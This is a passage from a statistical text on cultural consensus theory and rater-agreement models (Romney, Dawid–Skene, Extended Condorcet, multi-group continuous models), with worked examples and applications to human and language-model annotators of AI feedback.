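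The calculated probabilities were a reasonable guide to which answers to trust. All 28 inferred answers with a probability of at least 0.99 were correct. The three wrong answers had probabilities of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.98. The chances of error over all 40 questions add up to about 1.7 expected mistakes, so three is not surprising, especially since the calculation treats the estimated competences as exact.

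### All 41 students

With the full sample, competences estimated from matches correlated at 0.93 with competences scored from the true key. The estimates were slightly too high, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.49. Romney and colleagues report similar correlations for two university exams, 0.98 for 60 students answering five-option questions and 0.89 for 35 students answering four-option questions.

The method recovered every answer except one. Most students marked "Burton is the last name of the movie actor who portrayed Spartacus" as true, but the actor was Kirk Douglas. The method can't detect a mistake that most people share, because it infers the answers from agreement. Such a mistake also makes the people who share it look more competent, and Romney and colleagues think this question partly explains why the estimated competences were too high. With 41 students, the calculated probabilities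 were so close to 0 or 1 that Romney and colleagues found them uninteresting.

These tests show that the method works when people have learned the same facts to different degrees, but they can't show that it works for beliefs with no outside answer key. To study such beliefs, Romney and colleagues used data from 24 residents of a Guatemalan city who had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. Average competence was 0.82, and every classification had a probability above 0.9999.

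That figure is hard to take literally for tonsillitis, which 14 people considered contagious and 10 did not. Someone with a competence of 0.82 gives the key's answer 91% of the time. If that were true of all 24 people, a split this even would occur on about two questions in 100,000. Tonsillitis must be harder to classify than the model allows, or people have different beliefs about it. The calculated probability accounts for neither possibility.

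### How many raters are enough

Romney and colleagues also used the model to calculate how many raters a study needs. The number depends on the raters' average competence, the probability required before accepting an answer, and the share of questions whose correct answer must reach that probability. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a share of 95% and the second for 99%.

| Required probability of an answer | Average competence 0.5 | Average competence 0.6 | Average competence 0.7 |
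|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17 / 25 | 10 / 16 | 6 / 10 |
| 0.95 | 17 / 29 | 11 / 19 | 6 / 10 |
| 0.99 | 23 / over 30 | 14 / 20 | 9 / 13 |
| 0.999 | 29 / over 30 | 17 / 23 | 10 / 16 |

At a competence of 0.8, 12 raters meet even the strictest standard, for which 16 are needed at 0.7.

The entry for a competence of 0.7 and a required probability of 0.99 is nine raters. Each rater answers correctly 85% of the time, so each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$. With a five-to-four split, the majority leads by one vote, and its answer has a probability of only 0.85. With a six-to-three split, it leads by three, which multiplies the odds by about 182 and raises the probability to 0.994. At least six of the nine raters must therefore be right, and the chance of this is 96.6%, just above the 95% required.

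The table is for true–false questions and raters whose competence is equal and known, and it relies on all three of the model's assumptions. If competences differ, a sample with the same average never needs more raters. Romney and colleagues called the numbers a rough guide and left out averages below 0.5 because they doubted that groups with such low competence would share a culture in the model's sense.

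Local independence matters most here, because these small samples are sufficient only if each additional rater contributes new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what happens without it, using AI models as raters. Nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent raters:

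$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2,$$

where $k$ is the number of raters and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent raters with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Adding more models of this kind would not help much, because the formula never exceeds $1/\bar\phi$, which is about 2.6. Human raters also make the same mistakes, though less often. By Kohli's estimate, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset.

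### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

Majority vote gives every rater the same weight. This is the best rule if the 1986 model holds and everyone is equally competent, and it requires no estimates that could be wrong. The 1986 model improves on majority vote when competence varies, but it describes each rater with a single number, so a rater who calls too many replies unsafe could receive the same competence score as one who calls too few unsafe.

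An older model distinguishes such raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate errors in patient records when the patient's true answer is unavailable. In their model, the prevalence $\pi_k$ is the fraction of items whose true answer is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the true answer is $k$. Given the raters' answers, the probability that an item's true answer is $k$ is proportional to $\pi_k$ times the product of $\theta_{j,k,l}$ over the raters $j$ who judged it, where $l$ is rater $j$'s answer.

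Suppose a cautious rater marks 95% of unsafe replies and 50% of safe replies as unsafe. When this rater says "unsafe", the odds that the reply is unsafe rise by a factor of only 1.9, but when the rater says "safe", the odds that it is safe rise by a factor of 10. A model that gives each rater a single competence can't weight a rater's two answers so differently.

Analysts fit the model by expectation–maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". The algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates. For each item, analysts can start by setting each answer's probability to the share of raters who chose it. They calculate the prevalences and each rater's error rates from these probabilities, counting an item with a 70% chance of being unsafe as 0.7 of an unsafe item and 0.3 of a safe one. They then use these rates to recalculate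 the probabilities, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters choose category 1, a third chooses category 2, and the model overturns the majority.

| Rater | Answer given | Chance of this answer if the truth is 1 | Chance of this answer if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
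| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Only 20% of items belong to category 1. Multiplying each column's entries by the category's prevalence gives $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975$ for category 1 and $0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768$ for category 2. The majority's answer, category 1, therefore has a probability of only 0.11. This is partly because category 1 is rare, but the probability would still be only 0.34 if both categories were equally common, so the error rates alone are enough to overturn the vote.

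This flexibility requires more data. With five answer options, each rater has a table of 25 probabilities, 20 of which are free to vary, compared with one competence in the 1986 model. Those 20 numbers can't be estimated reliably for someone who has judged only a few replies. The Dawid–Skene model also has no term for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts it with GLAD, which gives each rater one ability and each item one difficulty but assumes that raters confuse all categories equally.

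The data also don't determine which category is which. With two categories, swapping their names and reversing every rater's error rates fits the data equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees better with majority votes, and the 1986 model rules out negative competence. Both solutions assume that most raters are right more often than wrong, which the raters' answers can't confirm.

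Kohli tested whether estimating error rates improves on majority vote for the nine language models. Each dataset in the table contributed 1,000 items. The first two datasets use the sentence task already described. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two replies.

| Percentage correct | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
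|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single model | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Expected if errors were independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The Dawid–Skene model did slightly better than majority vote on one dataset and worse on another. When raters share mistakes, the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence that they are reliable. The best single model did better than both methods on three of the four datasets, but picking it requires knowing the true answers. Weighting may still help with human raters, whose errors were less correlated, but Kohli's results are a good reason to compare any weighted result with a plain majority vote.

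### A Bayesian version without an objective key

Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?*, applied cultural consensus theory to a question whose answer can't be looked up. They recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person answered "true", "false" or "don't know" to 53 statements beginning "Most people feel loved when …". The statements covered topics such as gifts, pets, religion and controlling behaviour.

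Their model, the Extended Condorcet Model, relaxes two restrictions of the 1986 version. Items can differ in difficulty, so the probability that rater $i$ knows the key's answer to item $k$ is

$$D_{ik} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_k),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the rater's ability, $\delta_k$ is the item's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An average item has a difficulty of about 0, so a rater with an ability of 2 knows its answer 88% of the time. Raters can also handle uncertainty in different ways. A rater who doesn't know the answer guesses with probability $b_i$ and otherwise chooses "don't know". A guess is "true" with probability $g_i$. If the key says "true", the three responses have these probabilities:

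$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{true}) &= D_{ik} + (1-D_{ik})\,b_i\,g_i,\\
P(\text{false}) &= (1-D_{ik})\,b_i\,(1-g_i),\\
P(\text{don't know}) &= (1-D_{ik})(1-b_i).
\end{aligned}$$

The same model could be fitted to the "yes", "no" and "unsure" answers in DICES-350.

Oravecz and colleagues used Bayesian methods to estimate all the parameters, including the answer key, together. They chose prior distributions that assumed little, then drew thousands of sets of parameter values, with sets that were more probable given the prior and the answers drawn more often. The spread of these draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. This joint fit includes uncertainty about the raters when estimating uncertainty about the key, whereas the 1986 method estimates the raters' competences first and then treats them as exact when inferring the key.

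The answer key was practically certain for most statements. Nearly everyone agreed, for example, that people feel loved when someone cares for them or when their pets are happy to see them. The results for statements that divided the raters are more informative. The probabilities in the last column are calculated from the standard deviations that Oravecz and colleagues report for the key.

| Most people feel loved when … | Raters' average answer (true = 1, false = 0) | Estimated key | Approximate probability of "true" |
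|---|---|---|---|
| they attend a religious ceremony | 0.51 | True | over 99.9% |
| they feel close to nature | 0.46 | False | 40% |
| someone is polite to them | 0.38 | False | 23% |

Raters were about equally divided on religious ceremonies and on nature, yet the model gave a 99.9% probability that the shared answer for religious ceremonies was "true" and no clear answer for nature. Oravecz and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the raters who answered "true" about religious ceremonies had followed the key more closely on other items. The model treats those who answered "false" as mistaken, but religious and non-religious people might have different experiences of such ceremonies, in which case there would be no shared answer. The 99.9% figure depends on the assumption that a single key exists. A check on the whole dataset supported that assumption, but it can't rule out two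 keys that differ on only one or two statements.

Only about 5% of answers were "don't know", so most people guessed when they were unsure. Their estimated guessing habits ranged from nearly always "true" to nearly always "false". Men were less inclined than women to guess "true", and people in relationships were more inclined to do so than single people. A simple count of "true" answers would mix this response bias with beliefs about love. The group differences are tentative. Oravecz and colleagues highlighted four of about twenty associations, each with at least a 95% probability of being positive or of being negative, and about two would reach that threshold by chance.

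A single answer key is more plausible here than it would be for personal preferences, because raters judged what makes "most people" feel loved. Someone who dislikes receiving gifts could still correctly answer that gifts make most people feel loved, and a survey of people's own feelings could in principle check the key. If the statements had begun "I feel loved when …", two people could give opposite answers and both be right. Similarly, in feedback on language models, a rater can be wrong about whether most people would find a reply offensive, but a rater asked "Do you find this reply offensive?" is reporting their own reaction.

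## Testing whether the raters share one answer key

The 1986 model produces a competence for every rater and an answer to every question even when the raters share no answer key. An analyst should therefore check the assumption of a common truth before using either. The usual checks start from the agreement matrix, which has a row and a column for each rater and contains the corrected match rate of every pair.

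### The three usual checks

If all raters share one answer key, a single list of competences reproduces the whole matrix, apart from sampling error. To test this, an analyst continues the factor analysis that estimated the competences, finding a second list of numbers to fit what the first leaves unexplained, then a third to fit what still remains, and so on. Each list is a factor, and a rater's number on it is a loading. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the matrix it accounts for. With one key and no sampling error, the first eigenvalue is the sum of the squared competences and the rest are zero.

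Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, lists three criteria that analysts apply together. The first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, no rater should have a negative competence, and the average competence should be reasonably high.

The general-knowledge test that Romney and colleagues gave to 41 students passes easily. Its first five eigenvalues are 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96, so the first is about five times the second. All the loadings are positive, with an average of 0.54. The later eigenvalues are small and fall slowly, which is typical of random error. For $N$ raters and $M$ questions, a standard approximation puts the largest eigenvalue that error alone produces at about

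$$\big(1-\overline{D^2}\big)\left(1+\sqrt{N/M}\right)^2 \approx 0.68 \times 4.05 \approx 2.8,$$

where $\overline{D^2}$ is the average squared competence. The observed 2.71 therefore needs no second key to explain it.

The threshold of three is a convention. Romney and colleagues asked only that the first factor account for "several times" as much variance as the next. Gatewood and Cameron, in *Consensus Analysis and Subcultural Variation*, want a ratio of about 3.5 and an average competence between 0.5 and 0.9. Aunger points to a 1994 study, co-written by Romney, that claimed a consensus with ratios of around 2.5.

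### Two camps with different keys

A small calculation shows which kinds of disagreement the checks detect. Suppose ten raters answer true–false questions. Six follow one key and four follow another, and everyone has a competence of 0.8 on their own camp's key. Two members of the same camp have a corrected match rate of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Members of different camps have a rate of $0.64\rho$, where $\rho = 1 - 2d$ and $d$ is the fraction of questions on which the keys differ. Ignoring sampling error, and with 0.64 on the diagonal of the matrix, the two largest eigenvalues are

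$$0.64\left(5 \pm \sqrt{1 + 24\rho^2}\right).$$

| The keys differ on | First two eigenvalues | Ratio | Majority's loading | Minority's loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question (opposite keys) | 6.40 and 0 | Unlimited | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Half of the questions (unrelated keys) | 3.84 and 2.56 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A quarter of the questions | 4.89 and 1.51 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

If two groups of raters have opposite answer keys, their answers still produce a single factor, because each key can be worked out from the other. They therefore pass the eigenvalue ratio test, which groups with unrelated keys would fail. The division shows up in the negative loadings, which lower the average competence to 0.16. The two groups in the car-free streets example would produce this pattern if they were asked which reply is better.

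When the keys differ on a quarter of the questions, the data pass all three checks, with an average competence of 0.70. Minority raters follow their own key just as closely as majority raters follow theirs, but they receive lower competence scores. The model then uses these scores to weight each rater's vote on the answers. If all ten raters give their own group's answer to a question where the keys differ, the model assigns 99.7% probability to the majority's answer, even though four of the ten reject it.

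With camps of six and four, the ratio stays above 3 until the keys differ on about 27% of the questions. The result therefore depends on what else is in the survey. If the two keys differ on 20 of 40 questions, the ratio is 1.5 and the raters fail the test. Adding 40 questions on which the camps agree raises the ratio to 3.25, and the same raters pass even though they still disagree on the original 20. This could easily happen in a survey about language models that includes many statements about accuracy and fluency, which nearly everyone endorses.

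Small minorities are even harder to detect. If all raters are equally competent, a camp with less than a quarter of them can't bring the ratio below 3, whatever its answer key. For example, if eight raters share one key and the other two share an unrelated one, the ratio is 4. The two dissenters have loadings of 0, and the average competence is still 0.64, so an analyst who looked only at the three checks would conclude that the pair were guessing.

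*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes an alternative to the eigenvalue ratio. Measures of this type calculate the share of a simpler model's wrong predictions that another model avoids. When the keys differ on a quarter of the questions, the majority's key correctly predicts 82% of all ten raters' answers. Using each camp's own key raises this to 90%, which removes 44% of the errors. This comparison reveals the second key, which the ratio misses, but the analyst must know or estimate which camp each rater belongs to.

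### When a pass conceals disagreement

For rating scales, analysts usually use the correlation between two people's ratings instead of corrected match rates. Gatewood and Cameron tested for a shared answer key in the Turks and Caicos Islands, where 277 randomly sampled residents rated 119 statements about tourism on a five-point scale. The whole sample had a ratio of 4.5, an average competence of 0.499 and nine negative loadings. Gatewood and Cameron called this a marginal consensus and repeated the analysis for each group of islands.

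| Islands | Respondents | Eigenvalue ratio | Average competence | Negative loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Caicos | 22 | 7.2 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Grand Turk and Salt Cay | 74 | 6.0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Providenciales | 141 | 4.9 | 0.55 | 0 |
| North and Middle Caicos | 40 | 2.3 | 0.24 | 8 |

The people of North and Middle Caicos neither shared the view of tourism found elsewhere nor agreed on another. They made up only 14% of the sample, so their answers had little effect on the overall ratio.

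The second factor can help locate such differences. A person's loading on the first factor always shows how typical their answers are of the whole sample, but the second factor has no fixed meaning, so analysts have to compare its loadings with what they know about the respondents. Gatewood and Cameron tried 14 background variables, and only place of residence predicted the loadings on the second factor, explaining 15% of their variance. This approach works only if analysts have data on the characteristic that divides people.

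A disagreement can also matter a great deal even when it is too narrow to affect the ratio. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after childbirth and fitted a single key to the answers of 135 traditional birth attendants and other local women. The ratio was 5.5, every loading was positive and the average competence was 0.59.

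The researchers had left 14 doctors, nurses and other skilled birth attendants out of this analysis to compare them with the others. The skilled attendants' answers differed significantly from the local women's on only 20 questions, or 9%. In the two-camp calculation, keys that differ on 9% of the questions give a ratio above 10, so the data would almost certainly have passed the test with everyone included. But the 20 questions concerned what causes dangerous bleeding and how to treat it. For instance, 84% of the local women thought that malevolent spirits cause life-threatening bleeding, but none of the skilled attendants did. 93% of the skilled attendants knew that a retained placenta can cause forceful bleeding, compared with 37% of the local women.

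Examining individual items is therefore worthwhile for feedback on language models, even when the data clearly pass the test. If 5% of the items concern abortion or religion and raters split into camps only on those, the split will hardly affect the eigenvalues.

### What a failure means

Romney and colleagues give three possible explanations for a failed test: the questions do not belong to a culturally defined subject, the raters do not share knowledge of it, or something else has gone wrong. A failed test therefore does not establish that the raters form two camps.

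Their own example of a failure comes from the Guatemalan city where residents had sorted 27 diseases by contagiousness. Residents also said which of the diseases needed "hot" remedies and which needed "cold" ones, a distinction many writers had assumed was a shared belief in Latin America. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. For hot and cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative loadings.

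Romney and colleagues concluded that the residents had no coherent set of beliefs about which diseases need which remedy. To check whether the residents formed two opposed camps, as the loadings suggested, the researchers analysed the 12 people with positive loadings separately. If these people had shared a key, a dominant factor should have appeared, but the first two factors explained 24% and 22%, and some loadings were again negative.

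*Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* (Schuster, Brewis and colleagues, 2019) is a larger example. To test the assumptions behind a justice project funded by the United States, the researchers asked 392 Palestinians to answer "true" or "false" to 60 statements about women's rights, money and violence against women. The sample as a whole failed every check for a shared answer key, with a ratio of 2.4, an average competence of 0.32 and 36 negative competences.

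The researchers then looked for consensus within subgroups. The 197 women narrowly met the ratio threshold, at 3.016, but their average competence was only 0.37, and 14 of them had negative scores. The 195 men did not meet it, and neither did any subgroup of men. Residents of East Jerusalem, Nablus and villages had ratios between 3.1 and 3.7. None of the subgroups reached an average competence of 0.5, the level Schuster and colleagues treat as moderate agreement.

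They nonetheless describe the women as having a distinct cultural model and publish its answer key, but the evidence for this model is weak. A woman with a competence of 0.37 gives the key's answer 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tested at least 16 subgroups, so a few ratios slightly above 3 are not surprising. As a rough benchmark, if 197 people all followed a single key with a competence of 0.37 and differed only by chance, their answers to 60 questions should give a ratio of about 4.5. The women's ratio was well below that, which suggests that something besides weak agreement was dividing their answers.

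Gender also explained little of the division. Its association with the second factor was statistically clear, but it accounted for only about 5% of that factor's variance. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the statements. "Women are treated fairly in the family court" is about what happens, whereas "A woman with her own money has too much power" could be about local opinion or the respondent's own. People who read such a statement differently can give different answers even if they agree about everything else. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that the statements may not have covered a coherent subject.

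The negative result was still useful because it gave the project a reason not to treat "Palestinian culture" as having one view of women's empowerment. The researchers suggest interviewing men in more depth to find out what they think. A failed test among raters of language models is also a good reason to stop using a single answer key, but the analyst still has to find out whether the raters hold several coherent views, understand the questions differently or have no settled view.

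### Whether the consensus depends on the sample

Aunger objected that the method does not reliably identify a group's beliefs, even when the group has them. The evidence came from interviews about food avoidance with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Aunger reran the analysis with changes such as leaving out the youngest people, choosing different questions or coding the answers differently.

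The estimated consensus changed significantly each time. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group gave answer keys that differed almost as much as the keys from different ethnic groups. It was fairly easy to construct a subsample that failed the test, although the other analyses indicated a consensus. A person's competence depended on who else was in the sample. The people with the highest competence were not those with more schooling or a recognised role as keepers of traditional knowledge.

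Aunger also questions whether agreement is evidence of a shared culture. Beliefs about hot and cold foods come from ancient medicine and people learn them from one another, yet studies have repeatedly found too little agreement to pass the test. Americans have no such tradition, but they agreed about which foods are "hot" or "cold" as much as people who have one, apparently because they relied on spiciness and serving temperature. Raters of language models might likewise agree because the wording of a question suggests an answer.

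The method can be partly defended. Romney and colleagues had advised caution about single answers, and small samples will inevitably vary somewhat. If 40% of a population gives one answer and 60% the other, most people in a random sample of nine will give the less common answer 27% of the time. Aunger's referees also objected to his procedure, and he concedes that recoding answers as missing and using several coding schemes on the same data are irregular. His article summarises the Ituri results without giving eigenvalues, so readers cannot judge how clearly each subsample passed.

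In a 1996 paper on kinship terms, which Aunger quotes, Romney and co-authors also argue that the group's answers are a better estimate of what is in a person's mind than that person's own answers, because averages contain less random error. That is reasonable if everyone has learned the same system and makes occasional mistakes. But if people hold different views, using the group's answers replaces a dissenter's view with the majority's.

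Random variation is the easier part of Aunger's criticism to address. An analyst can draw many random subsamples of raters, refit the model and report which answers change. Adding raters will reduce this variation, but it won't determine whether young people belong in the sample or which questions represent the subject. If leaving out raters under 30 changes the key, someone has to decide whether the key should represent them.

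### Consensus among people and language models

*Carefully Considering Culture* uses the strength of the first factor to compare people with language models. The human data come from the World Values Survey and cover 146 questions in 12 domains, answered by people in ten countries. Five of the countries, including Peru and the United States, are ethnically diverse, and the other five, including Japan and Germany, are less so. The researchers asked ten language models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, to answer as someone from each country would. Each model was given six versions of the prompt, which produced 60 sets of answers per country.

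For each country and domain, the researchers fitted one consensus answer key to the people and another to the models, then compared the two groups in two ways. Consistency is the fraction of questions on which the two keys match after rounding. The difference in variance explained is the share of variance the first factor explains among the models minus the share it explains among people. A positive difference means the models agree with one another more than people do. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average for the diverse countries and the second is the average for the less diverse ones.

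| Domain | Consistency | Difference in variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptions of corruption | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.228 / 0.121 |
| Religious values | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.167 / 0.176 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 / 0.36 | −0.031 / −0.305 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.202 / 0.150 |
| Economic values | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.139 / 0.082 |

The researchers identify three patterns, which they name. On corruption and religion, the models mostly give people's consensus answers but agree with one another more than people do (consensus inflation). On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, the models' answers don't match the human key, and the models agree with one another less than people do (a consensus gap). On science and economics, the models agree with one another, but their answers usually differ from the human ones (a heterogeneity gap).

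These comparisons show that models can agree closely on wrong answers, but the exact numbers should be read with caution. The corruption questions have four possible answers and the science questions have ten, so an exact match is harder to achieve on science. Six answers from the same model are also not independent, which tends to raise agreement among the 60 sets. When the researchers repeated the analysis separately for each prompt and each model, domain still influenced the results most.

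Some domains also have very few questions. The researchers kept domains with as few as four, whereas Schuster and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 20. With five questions, correlations between people can produce at most four factors, so the first factor explains at least 25% of the variance even if everyone answers at random.

A high share of explained variance does not prove that people share a key, either. Suppose six people answer four corruption questions with 4, 4, 1 and 1, where 4 means that everyone in a given occupation is corrupt and 1 means that nobody is. Four other people answer 1, 1, 4 and 4. Any two people's answers have a correlation of 1 or −1, and the first factor explains 100% of the variance, just as it would if all ten had given the same answers. The four people's negative loadings would show the split, but the method in *Carefully Considering Culture* takes the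 loadings' absolute values, so all ten people would receive the maximum competence of 1.

The consensus is an average weighted by competence, so here it would be 2.8, 2.8, 2.2 and 2.2, which rounds to 3, 3, 2 and 2. Nobody in either camp gave any of these answers. A language model that always chose moderate answers could match this key perfectly and appear to represent the population, even though everyone in it held an extreme view.

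An analyst can legitimately reverse the signs of all the loadings together, because multiplying every loading by −1 describes the same factor. This is useful because software may return a factor on which nearly everyone is negative. The minority's loadings remain opposite to the majority's, so the analyst can then report how many people have negative loadings and fit the two sides separately to see whether each has its own answer key.

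## Estimating several consensuses from rating scales

Splitting raters by the signs of their loadings works best for two camps with opposite views. A more general method estimates the groups, their members and their answer keys together. Anders and Batchelder (2012) did this for true–false questions by extending the 1986 model. In their model, each rater belongs to one of several groups, and raters differ in how competently they follow their group's key.

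People who hold the same view can use a rating scale differently, so Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, model response bias and group membership together. Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025), in *The Interval Consensus Model*, describe the resulting model as a combination of CCT and latent class analysis.

### From a shared answer to a recorded score

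The continuous-response model is for slider answers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It converts each score $x$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the inverse of the logistic function. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.88 becomes about 2, and 0.12 becomes about −2.

Rater $i$ belongs to group $v_i$, whose answer key gives item $k$ the value $T_{v_i k}$. The rater forms a private judgement $Y_{ik}$, which equals the group's answer plus a normally distributed error:

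$$Y_{ik} = T_{v_i k} + \varepsilon_{ik}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ik} \sim N(0, \sigma_{ik}^2), \qquad \sigma_{ik} = \frac{\lambda_{v_i k}}{E_i}.$$

Here $\lambda_{v_i k}$ is the item's difficulty for that group and $E_i$ is the rater's competence, which can be any positive number. Doubling the competence halves the typical error. Gürkan and Suchow (2023) use this formula in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*. Anders and colleagues instead let $E_i$ stand for the size of a rater's errors and multiply it by the difficulty, so in their paper a high $E_i$ means low competence.

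The rater's habits then turn the judgement into a score:

$$\operatorname{logit}(x_{ik}) = a_i Y_{ik} + b_i.$$

The scale habit $a_i$ stretches or compresses a rater's judgements, so a rater with a value above 1 tends to give scores nearer the ends of the slider. The shift habit $b_i$ moves all of a rater's scores up or down.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo score the three replies about car-free streets from 0 to 100. Ana and Ben belong to group 1, whose key is 2 for P, 0 for R and −2 for Q. Cleo belongs to group 2, which has the opposite key. Ana and Cleo have neutral habits ($a = 1$, $b = 0$), but Ben compresses the scale and marks high ($a = 0.5$, $b = 1$). Without any error, they give these scores:

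| Reply | Group 1's key | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (broad expansion) | 2 | 88 | 88 | 12 |
| R (expansion with exemptions) | 0 | 50 | 73 | 50 |
| Q (streets open to cars) | −2 | 12 | 50 | 88 |

Ben likes Q as little as Ana does, although his rating of 50 looks neutral. Subtracting his shift from the logit of 0.50 and dividing the result by his scale habit gives $(0 - 1)/0.5 = -2$, which is the group's answer.

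Ben's habits also affect how consistent he looks. If Ana and Ben both have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of Ana's scores for P would fall between 82 and 92, and about two-thirds of Ben's between 85 and 90. Ben is only as competent as Ana, but his scores vary less because he compresses everything, including his errors. The model accounts for this by giving his recorded logits a standard deviation of $a_i\sigma_{ik}$.

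Item difficulty accounts for questions that everyone answers less precisely. Anders and colleagues asked 18 students to estimate the chances of 30 future events and found a single consensus. The students' errors were about twice as large for federal recognition of same-sex marriage in the United States as for new federal restrictions on firearms.

Stretching or shifting a rater's logits does not change their correlation with another rater's. Under the model, the correlation between two raters is therefore the product of three correlations: each rater's correlation with their own group's key, and the correlation between the two keys. The two-camp calculation in the previous section has the same structure, so small groups and groups with similar keys are again hard to detect.

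### Habits that a whole group shares

Ratings do not fully separate a group's answer key from its members' rating habits. If everyone in a group marked one logit higher, the scores would be the same as if every answer in the group's key were one logit higher. Anders and colleagues resolve this by fixing the average shift in each group at 0 and the typical scale habit at 1. A rater's estimated habits are then relative to those of other group members, and any habit the whole group shares becomes part of its answer key.

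A group can appear to hold different values when its members only use the rating scale differently. Suppose everyone holds the same view, but half of the raters use the whole slider and the other half stay near the middle. The model could fit one consensus answer key and allow for differences in how raters use the scale, or it could fit two groups, with one group's key a stretched version of the other's.

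Correlating the estimated keys helps to distinguish these cases. A correlation well below 1 means the groups order or space the items differently, which stretching or shifting the whole scale cannot explain. A correlation near 1 is ambiguous, because one group might give higher ratings out of habit or because it values everything more.

The second dataset that Anders and colleagues analysed contains both kinds of difference. In this survey, 66 people used a slider to rate how important 30 things are for good health, from not smoking to avoiding genetically modified food. The researchers chose a model with three groups:

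- The largest group, with 39 people, rated most items as less important than the others did. Its members placed most weight on not smoking, exercise, and fruit and vegetables, and little on "detoxifying" the body or avoiding genetically modified food.
- A group of 14 strongly opposed genetically modified food and thought less of animal products.
- A group of 13 also opposed genetically modified food but favoured animal products.

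The largest group's lower ratings could partly reflect a habit of giving low numbers. Its members also said they were less concerned about healthy living, averaging 77% compared with 87% in the group of 14, but they gave these answers as percentages too, so the same habit could have lowered both. That habit can't explain why the two smaller groups disagree about animal products. The correlations between the three keys, from 0.56 to 0.68, also suggest real differences alongside a good deal of agreement.

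The number of groups is less certain. The data support having more than one group much more clearly than they support having three. Anders and colleagues fitted the model with one, two and three groups, simulated new ratings from each fit, and compared the eigenvalues of the simulated and real data. The one-group model failed this check, while the two- and three-group models passed. The researchers preferred three groups partly because that model also reproduced how much the variation in ratings differed from item to item. They also compared the models on DIC, which measures fit with a penalty for complexity; lower scores are better. The one-group model scored 9,044, the better two-group model 9,001 and the chosen three-group model 8,996.

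Under ideal conditions, the method needs few raters. Anders and colleagues simulated 60 raters in three groups answering 30 items, and the model placed every rater in the right group. They report that it can recover groups of only six raters with 30 items, or 25 raters with nine items. But the simulated raters followed the model's assumptions exactly, which real raters won't. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* applies the method with CCTpack, a software package for fitting such models.

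### Answer keys for items nobody has rated

In the continuous-response model, a key is a list with a separate answer for each item. Someone who knows a group's view of 100 replies still has no prediction for the next one, however similar it is. Gürkan and Suchow replace the list with a function that calculates the answer from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a word, text or image. Similar items usually have similar embeddings. If $\phi_{kj}$ is the $j$th number in the embedding of item $k$, the answer of group $v$ is

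$$T_{vk} = \sum_j \omega_{vj}\,\phi_{kj},$$

where the weights $\omega_{vj}$ belong to the group and are the same for every item.

Suppose the embedding is a single number that measures support for car-free streets and is 1 for P, 0 for R and −1 for Q. A weight of 2 reproduces group 1's key, and a weight of −2 reproduces group 2's. If a language model writes a new reply that favours a limited trial and has an embedding of 0.5, the predicted answers are 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 2, or 73 and 27 on the slider.

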